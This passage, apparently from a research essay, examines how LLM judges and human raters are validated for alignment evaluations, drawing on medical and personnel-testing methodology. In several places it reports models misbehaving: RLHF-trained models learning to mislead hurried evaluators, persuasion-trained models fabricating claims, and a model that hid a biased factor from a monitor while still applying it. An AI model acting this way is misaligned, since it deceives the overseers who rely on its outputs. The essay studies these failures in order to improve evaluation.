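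Four other judges, using the same instructions, scored about as well on the held-out outputs as on the tuning set or slightly better, so the held-out outputs were not simply harder. Kimi K3, for instance, had a weighted kappa of 0.71 on both. The choice of judge also changed the study's findings. Contradictory data lowered faithfulness scores by 0.18 points with DeepSeek as the judge and by 0.05 with Kimi.

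Psychologists know the same effect from hiring tests, where an employer may combine several scores using the weights that best predict performance in one group of workers. The federal guidelines in eCFR warn that this makes the tests look more valid than they are, because the weights partly fit chance patterns in that group. They recommend using a large sample or cross-validation, which means testing the weights on people whose data weren't used to set them.

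Held-out labels only help if there are enough of them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 labelled samples, 20 to improve the judge and 10 to test it. The judge's alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of the ten test samples moved from complete disagreement to complete agreement, the average would rise by 0.10, so the whole improvement is smaller than the change one sample can produce. Held-out labels also become part of the tuning if researchers dislike the result, adjust the judge and test it again on the same labels.

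Changes to the rubric are harder to spot because they can influence labels that don't exist yet. Suppose a judge reliably detects when a model praises the user but often misses it when the model abandons a sound criticism. The researchers rewrite their definition of sycophancy to emphasise praise, and the judge's scores become more consistent. If they then give the experts the new definition, the experts will look for praise too. Agreement will rise, but the contamination will have made the criterion deficient, because the experts will pass over the abandoned criticism just as the judge does.

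*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a test of rubric revision in which the human labels did not depend on the revised rubrics. The labels came from three existing benchmarks, whose raters had used the original guidelines. A language model clarified the rubrics, five LLM judges applied them, and the researchers extracted the human labels for the test items only after they had finalized the design. The clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but not with the human raters. If the researchers had asked people to relabel everything under the clarified rubrics, agreement between the judges and the people might well have risen, but the researchers could not have told whether the labels had improved or the people had adopted the judges' reading.

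### Rechecking only the disagreements

Medical researchers have names for these faults. They compare the test under study, called the index test, with a reference standard. Diagnostic review bias occurs when the person interpreting the reference standard knows the index test's result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, but did not report that the doctors read the X-rays independently. A doctor who knows that the ultrasound was positive may look harder for a clot.

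Incorporation bias occurs when the index test is part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found it in research on how well police officers recognise drug use. The officers used a field sobriety test to diagnose impairment, and the studies used the same test as their standard for whether a person was impaired. Researchers introduce the same bias when they let a judge's verdict settle cases that annotators find difficult. Letting annotators read the judge's reasoning before labelling causes a different problem, review bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of a practice in traditional Chinese medicine, identified a risk of incorporation bias because the appearance of the tongue may be part of the definition of the syndromes it is supposed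 to detect. It concluded that no later statistical adjustment could make the reference standard independent of the test.

A third practice is discrepancy analysis. Researchers compare the index test with an imperfect standard, then apply another test, the resolver, only to the cases on which the two disagree. This introduces a bias even if the resolver never makes a mistake.

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, the judge and the expert each catch 60 of the 100 real cases. If their misses are unrelated, both catch 36 cases, only one catches another 48, and both miss the remaining 16. Measured against the expert's labels, the judge's sensitivity is 36 out of 60, or 60%, which is correct. A flawless recheck of the 48 disagreements then confirms that all of them are real, bringing the known cases to 84. The judge caught 60 of these, so its measured sensitivity rises to 71%, which is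 too high because nobody rechecked the 16 cases that both had missed.

If m is the share of real cases that both raters miss, then after a flawless recheck of the disagreements

measured sensitivity = true sensitivity / (1 − m)

The judge's true sensitivity is 60% in every row of the table.

| Pattern of misses | Caught by both | Caught by one | Caught by neither | Sensitivity against the expert | Sensitivity after the recheck |
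|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 36 | 48 | 16 | 60% | 71% |
| Related through difficulty | 52 | 16 | 32 | 87% | 88% |
| Identical | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

After the recheck, real cases that only the judge had caught no longer count as false alarms. When the raters' misses are unrelated, the recheck also raises the estimated rate of misbehaviour from 6% to 8.4%, closer to the true 10%. But it never lowers the judge's measured sensitivity in these examples, and it helps least when the raters share the most errors. If whoever does the rechecking sees the judge's verdicts and always defers to them, the list of known cases becomes identical to the judge's list, and the judge's measured sensitivity is 100%.

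*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard and reported that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because of this bias. The method is still used. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results and then reported improved agreement of 95.3% on positive cases. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its discrepancies but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance. Hida and colleagues similarly kept their first round as the main result.

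### Keeping the judge out of the labels

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid most of these problems. It studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow examples of bad advice lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. To check it, they drew 80 answers at random from each of four experimental conditions, and two annotators independently labelled all 320. The annotators saw only the question and the answer, not the condition or the judge's verdict. A third person, also blinded, settled their six disagreements.

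Because the sample did not depend on the judge's verdicts, it could include answers that the judge had wrongly passed. The judge flagged 40 of the 47 answers that the people found misaligned, a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 73–95%). It also flagged three answers that the people considered acceptable.

To check whether these figures held in their other experiments, which used different kinds of prompts, Liu and colleagues had another blinded rater label 80 more answers, including many they expected to be difficult. The rater agreed with all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 more answers it should have flagged. One rater and a deliberately difficult sample can't establish how often the judge fails. But if the researchers had reviewed only the flagged answers, as users of Petri do when they read the transcripts with the most worrying scores, the judge would have appeared to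 make no mistakes.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) used human annotators to decide whether model-written messages were genuine follow-ups to a conversation. The annotators saw no judge's label or reasoning. They labeled a difficult sample, which included both cases where two LLM judges disagreed and cases where they agreed, and a representative sample, which reflected the natural mix. On the difficult sample, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the annotators more (kappa 0.69) than the larger GPT-5.4 did (kappa 0.48), so the larger model would have been a poor standard for checking the smaller one.

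Blinding the raters removes only the judge's direct influence on them. A transcript can still mislead both the judge and the raters, and the researchers may already have adjusted the rubric to match the judge.

Rechecking a random sample of agreements can expose some of the remaining errors, but the sample must be large when misbehaviour is rare. If the two raters' misses are unrelated, a random 100 of the 916 transcripts they both passed would contain none of the 16 missed cases about 16% of the time. Even with a sample of 300, the estimate of 16 missed cases would have a margin of error of about 11. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues consider it an open question whether adding such a sample is enough to remove the bias from discrepancy analysis.

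Researchers can instead build a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule and leaves out the test under study. For sabotage in code, they might combine a blinded expert's label with an automatic check of whether the program works. They must choose the rule before seeing the judge's results, and the choice has large effects. Suppose each component catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. If the rule requires a flag from only one component, the composite finds 84 of the 100 real cases but also wrongly flags about 88 of the 900 clean transcripts. If it requires both, the false cases drop to about 2, but the composite finds only 36 of the real ones. Researchers could also use expert panels or latent class models, which estimate accuracy statistically instead of by a fixed rule, but both have their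 own difficulties.

Leaving the judge out of the composite prevents incorporation bias, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note, but only if its verdicts do not influence another component. An expert who has read the judge's reasoning would carry that influence into the labels, and a second LLM judge would make many of the same errors.

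## What experts miss, and when their judgment defines the answer

Hiding the judge's verdicts from experts keeps their labels independent, but it doesn't help them notice more. Reviewers who read a coding agent's transcript see what the agent wrote and did, but usually not why. They may have ten minutes to review work that took the agent hours. If they lack the time or skill to check the code, they may go by how careful and fluent the agent's explanation sounds, which would make their ratings a deficient criterion.

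To find out how much raters miss, researchers need tasks where they can establish the right answer without asking the raters.

### When training rewards approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers the reward model scores highly. If people approve of certain wrong answers, the first model may learn to give more of them.

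In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

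| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in accuracy don't affect it. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

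The evaluators remained careful, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training and writing slightly more tests for them. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program from before training passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

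The programming task also shows how such evaluators would mislead a validation study. In a pilot, evaluators checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they imitated this behavior by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This check correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63). The full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem and served as the answer key, correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49. A researcher who chose the measure that agreed best with people would have preferred the two-test check to the answer key, even though using that check as a reward had taught the model to write wrong programs that people accepted.

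When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled the evaluators far less often. This suggests the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small, even for 2024. Experts with a day to spare would have caught more errors, though few people who label transcripts have a day for each one. The answer key for the reading questions also came from people, with three to five working on each question without a time limit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about hurried evaluators but weaker evidence about careful experts.

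*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a receiver's beliefs. The models became more persuasive and fabricated more. In one setting, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against a stubborn receiver used false information more often than those trained against a neutral one. Raters who are hard to convince may therefore encourage fabrication unless they also check the claims.

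*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a quiz with known answers to test how people respond to persuasion. Quiz-takers were more accurate when a persuader steered them towards the right answer and less accurate when steered away from it. Both effects were larger when the persuader was a language model rather than a person with a financial incentive. Someone who reads a model's defence of its own work before rating it is in a similar position to the quiz-takers.

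### What radiologists' grades leave out

Most real work has no answer key, but a measure from another source can still reveal what experts leave out. Radiologists grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a decades-old scale developed among white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't measure.

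Researchers trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologists' grades, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. On a standard pain questionnaire, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the rest. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

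The network received only the images, so the extra information must have been in them. It predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, so inferring patients' race from the X-rays can't fully explain its advantage. If the researchers had validated it against the radiologists' grades, they would have counted its most useful disagreements with those grades as errors, just as a perfect judge loses marks wherever an expert's labels are wrong.

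Patients' reports are not a gold standard for knee damage either. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using. The reports were useful because they didn't depend on what radiologists had learned to look for. The choice of patients mattered too. Removing all Black patients from the training data roughly halved the network's advantage over the grades in explaining the racial gap.

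In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf observed how managers at a large American hospital dealt with such labels. Over 11 months, the managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, assessed five AI tools for reading medical images. The developers had reported high accuracy, such as an AUC of 0.989 for a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. AUC is the probability that a tool scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the hospital's own trials, all five tools did worse than expected.

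The managers began to question the labels, which developers call "ground truth". For three of the tools, these labels were radiologists' opinions. A manager assessing the bone-age tool admitted to having "no idea how good" the experts were. The managers also found that radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had judged each image without looking at the patient's earlier ones. The developers had wanted people and AI to work from the same material, but in ordinary practice, skipping the earlier images would count as malpractice.

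Validation studies of LLM judges often give the expert and the judge the same transcript. This makes the comparison fair, but it also withholds evidence the expert would normally use. An engineer who suspected an agent of sabotage would run its code, read the server logs and look at its earlier work.

The developers of the two breast cancer tools had relied on stronger evidence than the hospital did, such as biopsies and, for one of the tools, follow-up after a year. The hospital's trials used a single radiologist's judgment for most cases, so the disappointing results could have come from the tools or from the hospital's labels, and the managers left both tools' future open. They took the other three tools further without having established how accurate those tools were. One of the three measured brain tumours, and one manager thought the existing method was so poor that almost anything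 would be an improvement.

### When to trust expert intuition

Experts are very good at some kinds of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) largely agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that visible cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and people must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, and they had expected to disagree.

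Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, even though they couldn't at first explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts, by contrast, did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complex to predict.

Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which case applies. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, even when its quality is low. This may help explain why Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more of the wrong arguments with full confidence after RLHF had made the arguments more consistent.

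Some judgments about AI behaviour meet the first condition. Anyone can learn to see that a model refused a request or deleted a file. Cues for deception are much less reliable, partly because training can remove them. The loan-summary model described earlier stopped mentioning nationality once a monitor penalised it, but kept treating applicants differently. Companies also release new models every few months, so a cue that raters learned from one model may not work on the next.

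The second condition is harder to meet. A person who labels a transcript as honest seldom finds out whether it was. More often they learn whether other raters or an LLM judge agreed with them, which can mislead them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His example is an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. Researchers risk a milder version of this when they tune a judge to match their own labels and then treat its agreement as evidence that the labels were right.

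Expertise in one task may not help much with a related one. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is the norm. Similarly, an experienced programmer may have found thousands of accidental bugs but never practised finding bugs that someone hid deliberately.

These conditions apply to intuition, but raters don't have to rely on intuition alone when they can run a program or look up a source. Researchers can also supply the missing feedback by training raters on tasks with answer keys or on models with planted faults. It is unclear whether the skill carries over to misbehaviour that nobody planted.

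Even where outcomes are known, mechanical rules are often more accurate than expert judgment. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between the two, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in about half of them, and the professionals did better in only eight. The rules' main advantage was consistency. But building such a rule requires a reliable criterion, and alignment researchers don't have one.

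### When judgment defines the answer

All these cases depend on there being a right answer that the raters can miss. For some properties, there may be no right answer apart from the raters' judgment. Suppose a company wants its assistant's tone to be acceptable to its customers. If the customers have read the replies properly and find the tone acceptable, then it is acceptable. A metric whose results differ from their ratings is wrong, so measuring its agreement with those ratings measures its accuracy.

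Personnel psychologists accept something similar. Gottfredson writes that choosing a measure of job performance is ultimately a judgment about how highly an organisation values different types of performance. For example, a shop's owner cannot determine by experiment whether speed should matter more than courtesy.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human ratings can play in training, and the same roles apply to validation. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment, and the designers can then overrule them. They may provide evidence about an independent fact, and can then be wrong about it. Or they may have authority to decide the answer, as representatives of the wider population. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding which role fits each one.

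The argument that judgment defines the answer is strongest where annotators have authority over the question, but experts don't necessarily have that authority. If customers decide what tone is acceptable, a panel of AI specialists can only provide evidence about what customers think. The panel can be wrong, and the company can check by asking the customers.

The argument fails where the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Even if every rater approves a model's answer that a drug is safe to take with alcohol, the drug may still be dangerous. Raters also can't decide by vote whether a model meant to conceal something, however hard that is to establish.

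Later harm is similar. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Patients are the authority on whether they feel comforted, but they can be mistaken about what will make them well. Similarly, a patient's report of knee pain comes close to settling how much pain there is, but it is only evidence about what is wrong with the knee.

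Many of the qualities that alignment evaluations measure have several parts, and a rater may be able to judge only some of them. A helpful answer to a tax question must be one the user can understand and wants to read, and the user is a good judge of that. It must also be correct, but someone who needed to ask may not be able to tell whether it is. A single helpfulness rating combines these parts, so an evaluation's high correlation with users' ratings could come entirely from the part users can judge.

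### Ratings without a preference behind them

Even where people's preferences would define the answer, a rating may not record a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research into "non-attitudes", answers people give when they have no opinion. In a classic 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers.

They looked for the same problem in AI training data by comparing ratings that the same annotator had given to identical or similar material. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear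 reactor's safety systems and a zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For instance, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

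The 57% is a share of conflicting ratings, not of all ratings, and about four in five of the PRISM pairs were consistent. The classification also depended partly on content. Conflicting scores for a routine greeting counted as non-attitudes because the researchers saw no plausible basis for a preference about it. The evidence shows that some ratings don't reflect a settled opinion, but it doesn't establish how many.

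The inconsistency in PluriHarms did not look random, so adding annotators would not necessarily average it out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the gap in ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce better models. But anyone who validated a judge against the majority verdicts would be using a standard that depended heavily on which annotators they kept.

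Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant rejected a reply that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when it appeared as their own choice.

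This is better evidence about explanations than about preferences. The participants no longer had the two responses side by side, so some may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked. Some of their explanations also fitted the response they had originally chosen. But the result suggests that asking raters for reasons is an unreliable way to find out what their ratings mean.

LLM judges had a different weakness. Under explicit pressure to change its choice, the typical judge gave up its original preference about 91% of the time, though nine of the fifteen that Wu tested almost always detected when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them.

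Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several signs of a genuine preference. It stays much the same over time and under different wordings, predicts what the person chooses, and fits their related attitudes. Many simple comparisons, such as between a clear answer and a garbled one, probably meet this standard. But annotators can be consistent without rating what the researchers had in mind. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", and both can pass every repeat test.

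## When experts disagree

Two annotators who interpret "helpful" differently will often disagree, even if each is consistent. Researchers usually treat such disagreement as noise around a right answer. They either correct the validity coefficient for it or merge the ratings into one label per item before computing anything.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in a criterion makes a measure look less valid than it is. If a tired expert scores some transcripts almost at random, even a perfect judge can't predict those scores, and its correlation with the expert falls. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how to undo this. Random noise in two measures, x and y, multiplies their true correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so researchers divide by the same amount:

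corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

In an example from military personnel research, two measures correlated at 0.43 and had reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.85. The corrected correlation is 0.43 / √(0.72 × 0.85), or 0.55. It estimates how closely the two would correlate if neither contained random noise.

Employers have to use a hiring test with all its noise, so researchers who validate one often correct only for noise in the criterion, which is usually a supervisor's rating. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) found that two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employees correlate at 0.52 on average. Dividing a validity of 0.40 by √0.52 raises it to 0.55. This nearly doubles the share of variance in job performance that the test explains (the squared correlation), from 16% to 31%.

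Older studies had found that hiring tests explained at most about 16% of the variance in performance, while many newer ones put a single test at between 16% and 36%. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, doubted this increase and attributed much of it to researchers' readiness to correct their results using very low reliability estimates. When they applied the usual corrections to several tests at once, the tests together explained a suspiciously large share of the variance in performance. For example, if a set of tests together explains 40% of the variance in supervisors' ratings, and those ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the corrected figure is 77%.

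The dispute is partly about what the 0.52 measures. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argued in 2000 that two supervisors are not interchangeable. One may see an employee with customers while the other reads the employee's reports, and both may be right about what they saw. If some of their disagreement reflects real differences in performance, treating all of it as random error makes the correction too large. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that anything specific to one supervisor's ratings is error when the aim is to measure overall performance.

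Reliability also varies a lot around the average. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found that reliability depends on the type of job. For nonmanagerial positions it was 0.68, and correcting for that would raise a validity of 0.40 to only 0.49. The meta-analysis recommends using reliabilities from the same job or organisation instead of one overall average.

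Even with the right reliabilities, the correction fails when raters share errors, because an error that recurs across raters counts as signal. In the shared-error model described earlier, with s = 1, the correlation is 0.89 between the judge and the expert, between two experts, and between two runs of the judge. A researcher would therefore put both reliabilities at 0.89. The corrected correlation is then 0.89 / √(0.89 × 0.89), or 1.0, although the judge's accuracy is 0.67.

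The correction can also underestimate the judge's accuracy. If the experts had one error in common and the judge had an unrelated error of the same size, the judge's scores would correlate with the experts' at 0.44. The corrected figure would be 0.50, well below the judge's true accuracy. The correction estimates how closely a noise-free judge would agree with the average of many similar experts, who may all share the same error.

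### What physicians disagree about

Whether disagreement is mostly noise is partly an empirical question. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that tests language models on medical conversations, has unusually good data on it. Physicians marked whether a model's response met a written criterion, such as one about referring emergencies or asking for missing context. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

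The experts disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the labels were "met", chance would have produced disagreement on about 35%, so kappa was a little under 0.4.

The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variance in the labels and the physician judging it explained 2.4%, so differences in strictness between physicians were not the main cause of disagreement. Seven physicians were outliers, but leaving out their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement also varied little between medical specialties.

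The other 81.8% of the variance includes real differences between responses, where one clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. They interpret it as noise specific to each case. The disagreement rate implies that roughly 60% of the variance in the labels comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. Criteria explained only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

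The most useful finding concerns the physicians' uncertainty. In a separate process, a group had tagged some of the conversations by the cause of the uncertainty. Some conversations lacked information the user could have supplied or were ambiguously worded, while others involved unsettled medical questions.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
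| Unsettled medicine only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation was missing information, but no different when the medicine was unsettled. Unsettled medicine may have made no difference because the physicians were checking a response against a criterion, not choosing a treatment, and two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that the response admitted the uncertainty. The comparison did not adjust for the criteria involved, so disagreement may have been higher in conversations with missing information because their criteria were harder to apply. The tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

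No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same atypical sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

If raters disagree because they lack information, the evaluation's designers can reduce the disagreement by supplying more. For example, two raters may disagree about whether an agent lied about a file because neither can see whether the agent opened it. A log of the agent's actions would settle the question, while a third rater would only break the tie.

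OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, as the grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas regard physicians' disagreement as a ceiling on such figures, but that ceiling is higher than the physicians' own agreement rate. Two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, and when they split, any grader matches one of them. A grader that also matched them whenever they agreed would agree with an individual physician about 89% of the time. A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

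### More than one reasonable answer

Most validation studies merge the ratings into one "gold" label, which hides this kind of disagreement. If all five raters call one transcript sycophantic and only three say the same of another, a majority vote gives both transcripts the same label. A judge that passes the second transcript is then penalized as much as one that passes the first, even though two raters agreed with it. In HealthBench, exactly two physicians rated 94% of cases, so a split between them leaves no majority.

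Merging raters' labels into one is reasonable if the minority made a mistake. But raters can also disagree because the criterion allows more than one reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and traces the problem to a step before merging, when researchers collect the ratings. Researchers normally use forced choice, in which a rater must pick a single answer. A rater who thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible still has to choose one, and the label doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

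They propose instead asking each rater for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no task has three possible sets: yes, no, or both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), calls a task underspecified when it has more possible sets than options, because forced choice then loses information. Adding a "maybe" option fixes a yes-or-no task if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

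One model treats a forced-choice rating as the result of three steps. The rater starts with a stable set of answers that they would endorse after careful thought. Lapses of attention may then add or remove an answer. Finally, the rater picks one answer from the set. People and LLM judges can agree completely on which answers are reasonable and still pick different ones, for example if people lean towards "toxic" to be safe and the judge leans towards "not toxic".

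This can make researchers choose the wrong judge. For example, suppose 60 of 100 replies are clear and 40 are borderline. Everyone considers both answers reasonable for the borderline replies, but people always pick "toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A interprets every reply as people do but picks "not toxic" for the borderline ones. Judge B misinterprets 15 of the clear replies and picks "toxic" for all the borderline ones.

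| | Agreement under forced choice | Agreement between response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 100% |
| Judge B | 85% | 85% |

Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Standard validation with forced-choice ratings sometimes selected a judge that performed worse than the one their method selected, by up to 31%.

They care about a judge's performance in two uses: filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to block, and estimating how common a property is. Both require someone to set a threshold, such as counting a reply as toxic if at least half of raters include "toxic" among the reasonable answers. The threshold is a policy decision, but forced choice leaves part of it to whatever raters habitually do when they can't decide.

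Response sets suit many alignment evaluations. If a model softens its criticism after mild pushback, for example, "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic" may both be defensible answers, and it is useful to know that raters think so. But response sets only record which answers raters find reasonable. If a model planted a bug that no rater noticed, every rater's set will contain only "honest".

### Replacing one annotator with a model

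Other researchers keep the individual ratings and compare a model with the people who gave them. When those people disagree, it is unfair to expect the model to match their merged label perfectly, since no single person would. For this purpose, it is better to test whether the model agrees with the raters as well as one of them agrees with the rest.

The Alternative Annotator Test, or Alt-Test, leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did. The Statistical Turing Test replaces one annotator with the model and checks whether agreement within the group stays about the same, so it can reject a model for being more consistent than people. Both tests require the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet this requirement.

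Their own test, the AltRA-Test, drops the requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can supply them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats.
2. For each sampled item, draw three human labels at random and calculate the agreement among them across all the items, R_h. Omar and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha.
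3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's label and calculate the agreement again, R_m.
4. Subtract R_h from R_m and add a small allowance, 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
5. Repeat this many times (300 in their experiments). The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The allowance lets a model increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement with the model included may fall to 0.56.

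Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on the 20 datasets, which included text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning prompts, the models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). When each judge used the prompting method that suited it best, the number rose to 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed at 0.90 and even the best judge lowered agreement to 0.61. So a team that has validated a judge for flattery can't assume it will work for sabotage. The models that passed usually needed around 100 items, compared with the 40 transcripts in Bloom's validation.

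A pass means the model is about as good as a typical annotator from that group, judged by the group's own standards. This means little if the annotators rarely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

The group can also contain subgroups with different views. Omar and colleagues tested models on DICES-350, a dataset of people's safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Four models passed with all the annotators pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, passed in each of 13 demographic groups tested separately. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

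Adding the model increased agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. That may be true if the model is picking up what the people correctly see, but their simulations of shared bias showed that a model is also more likely to pass if it repeats mistakes the people share.

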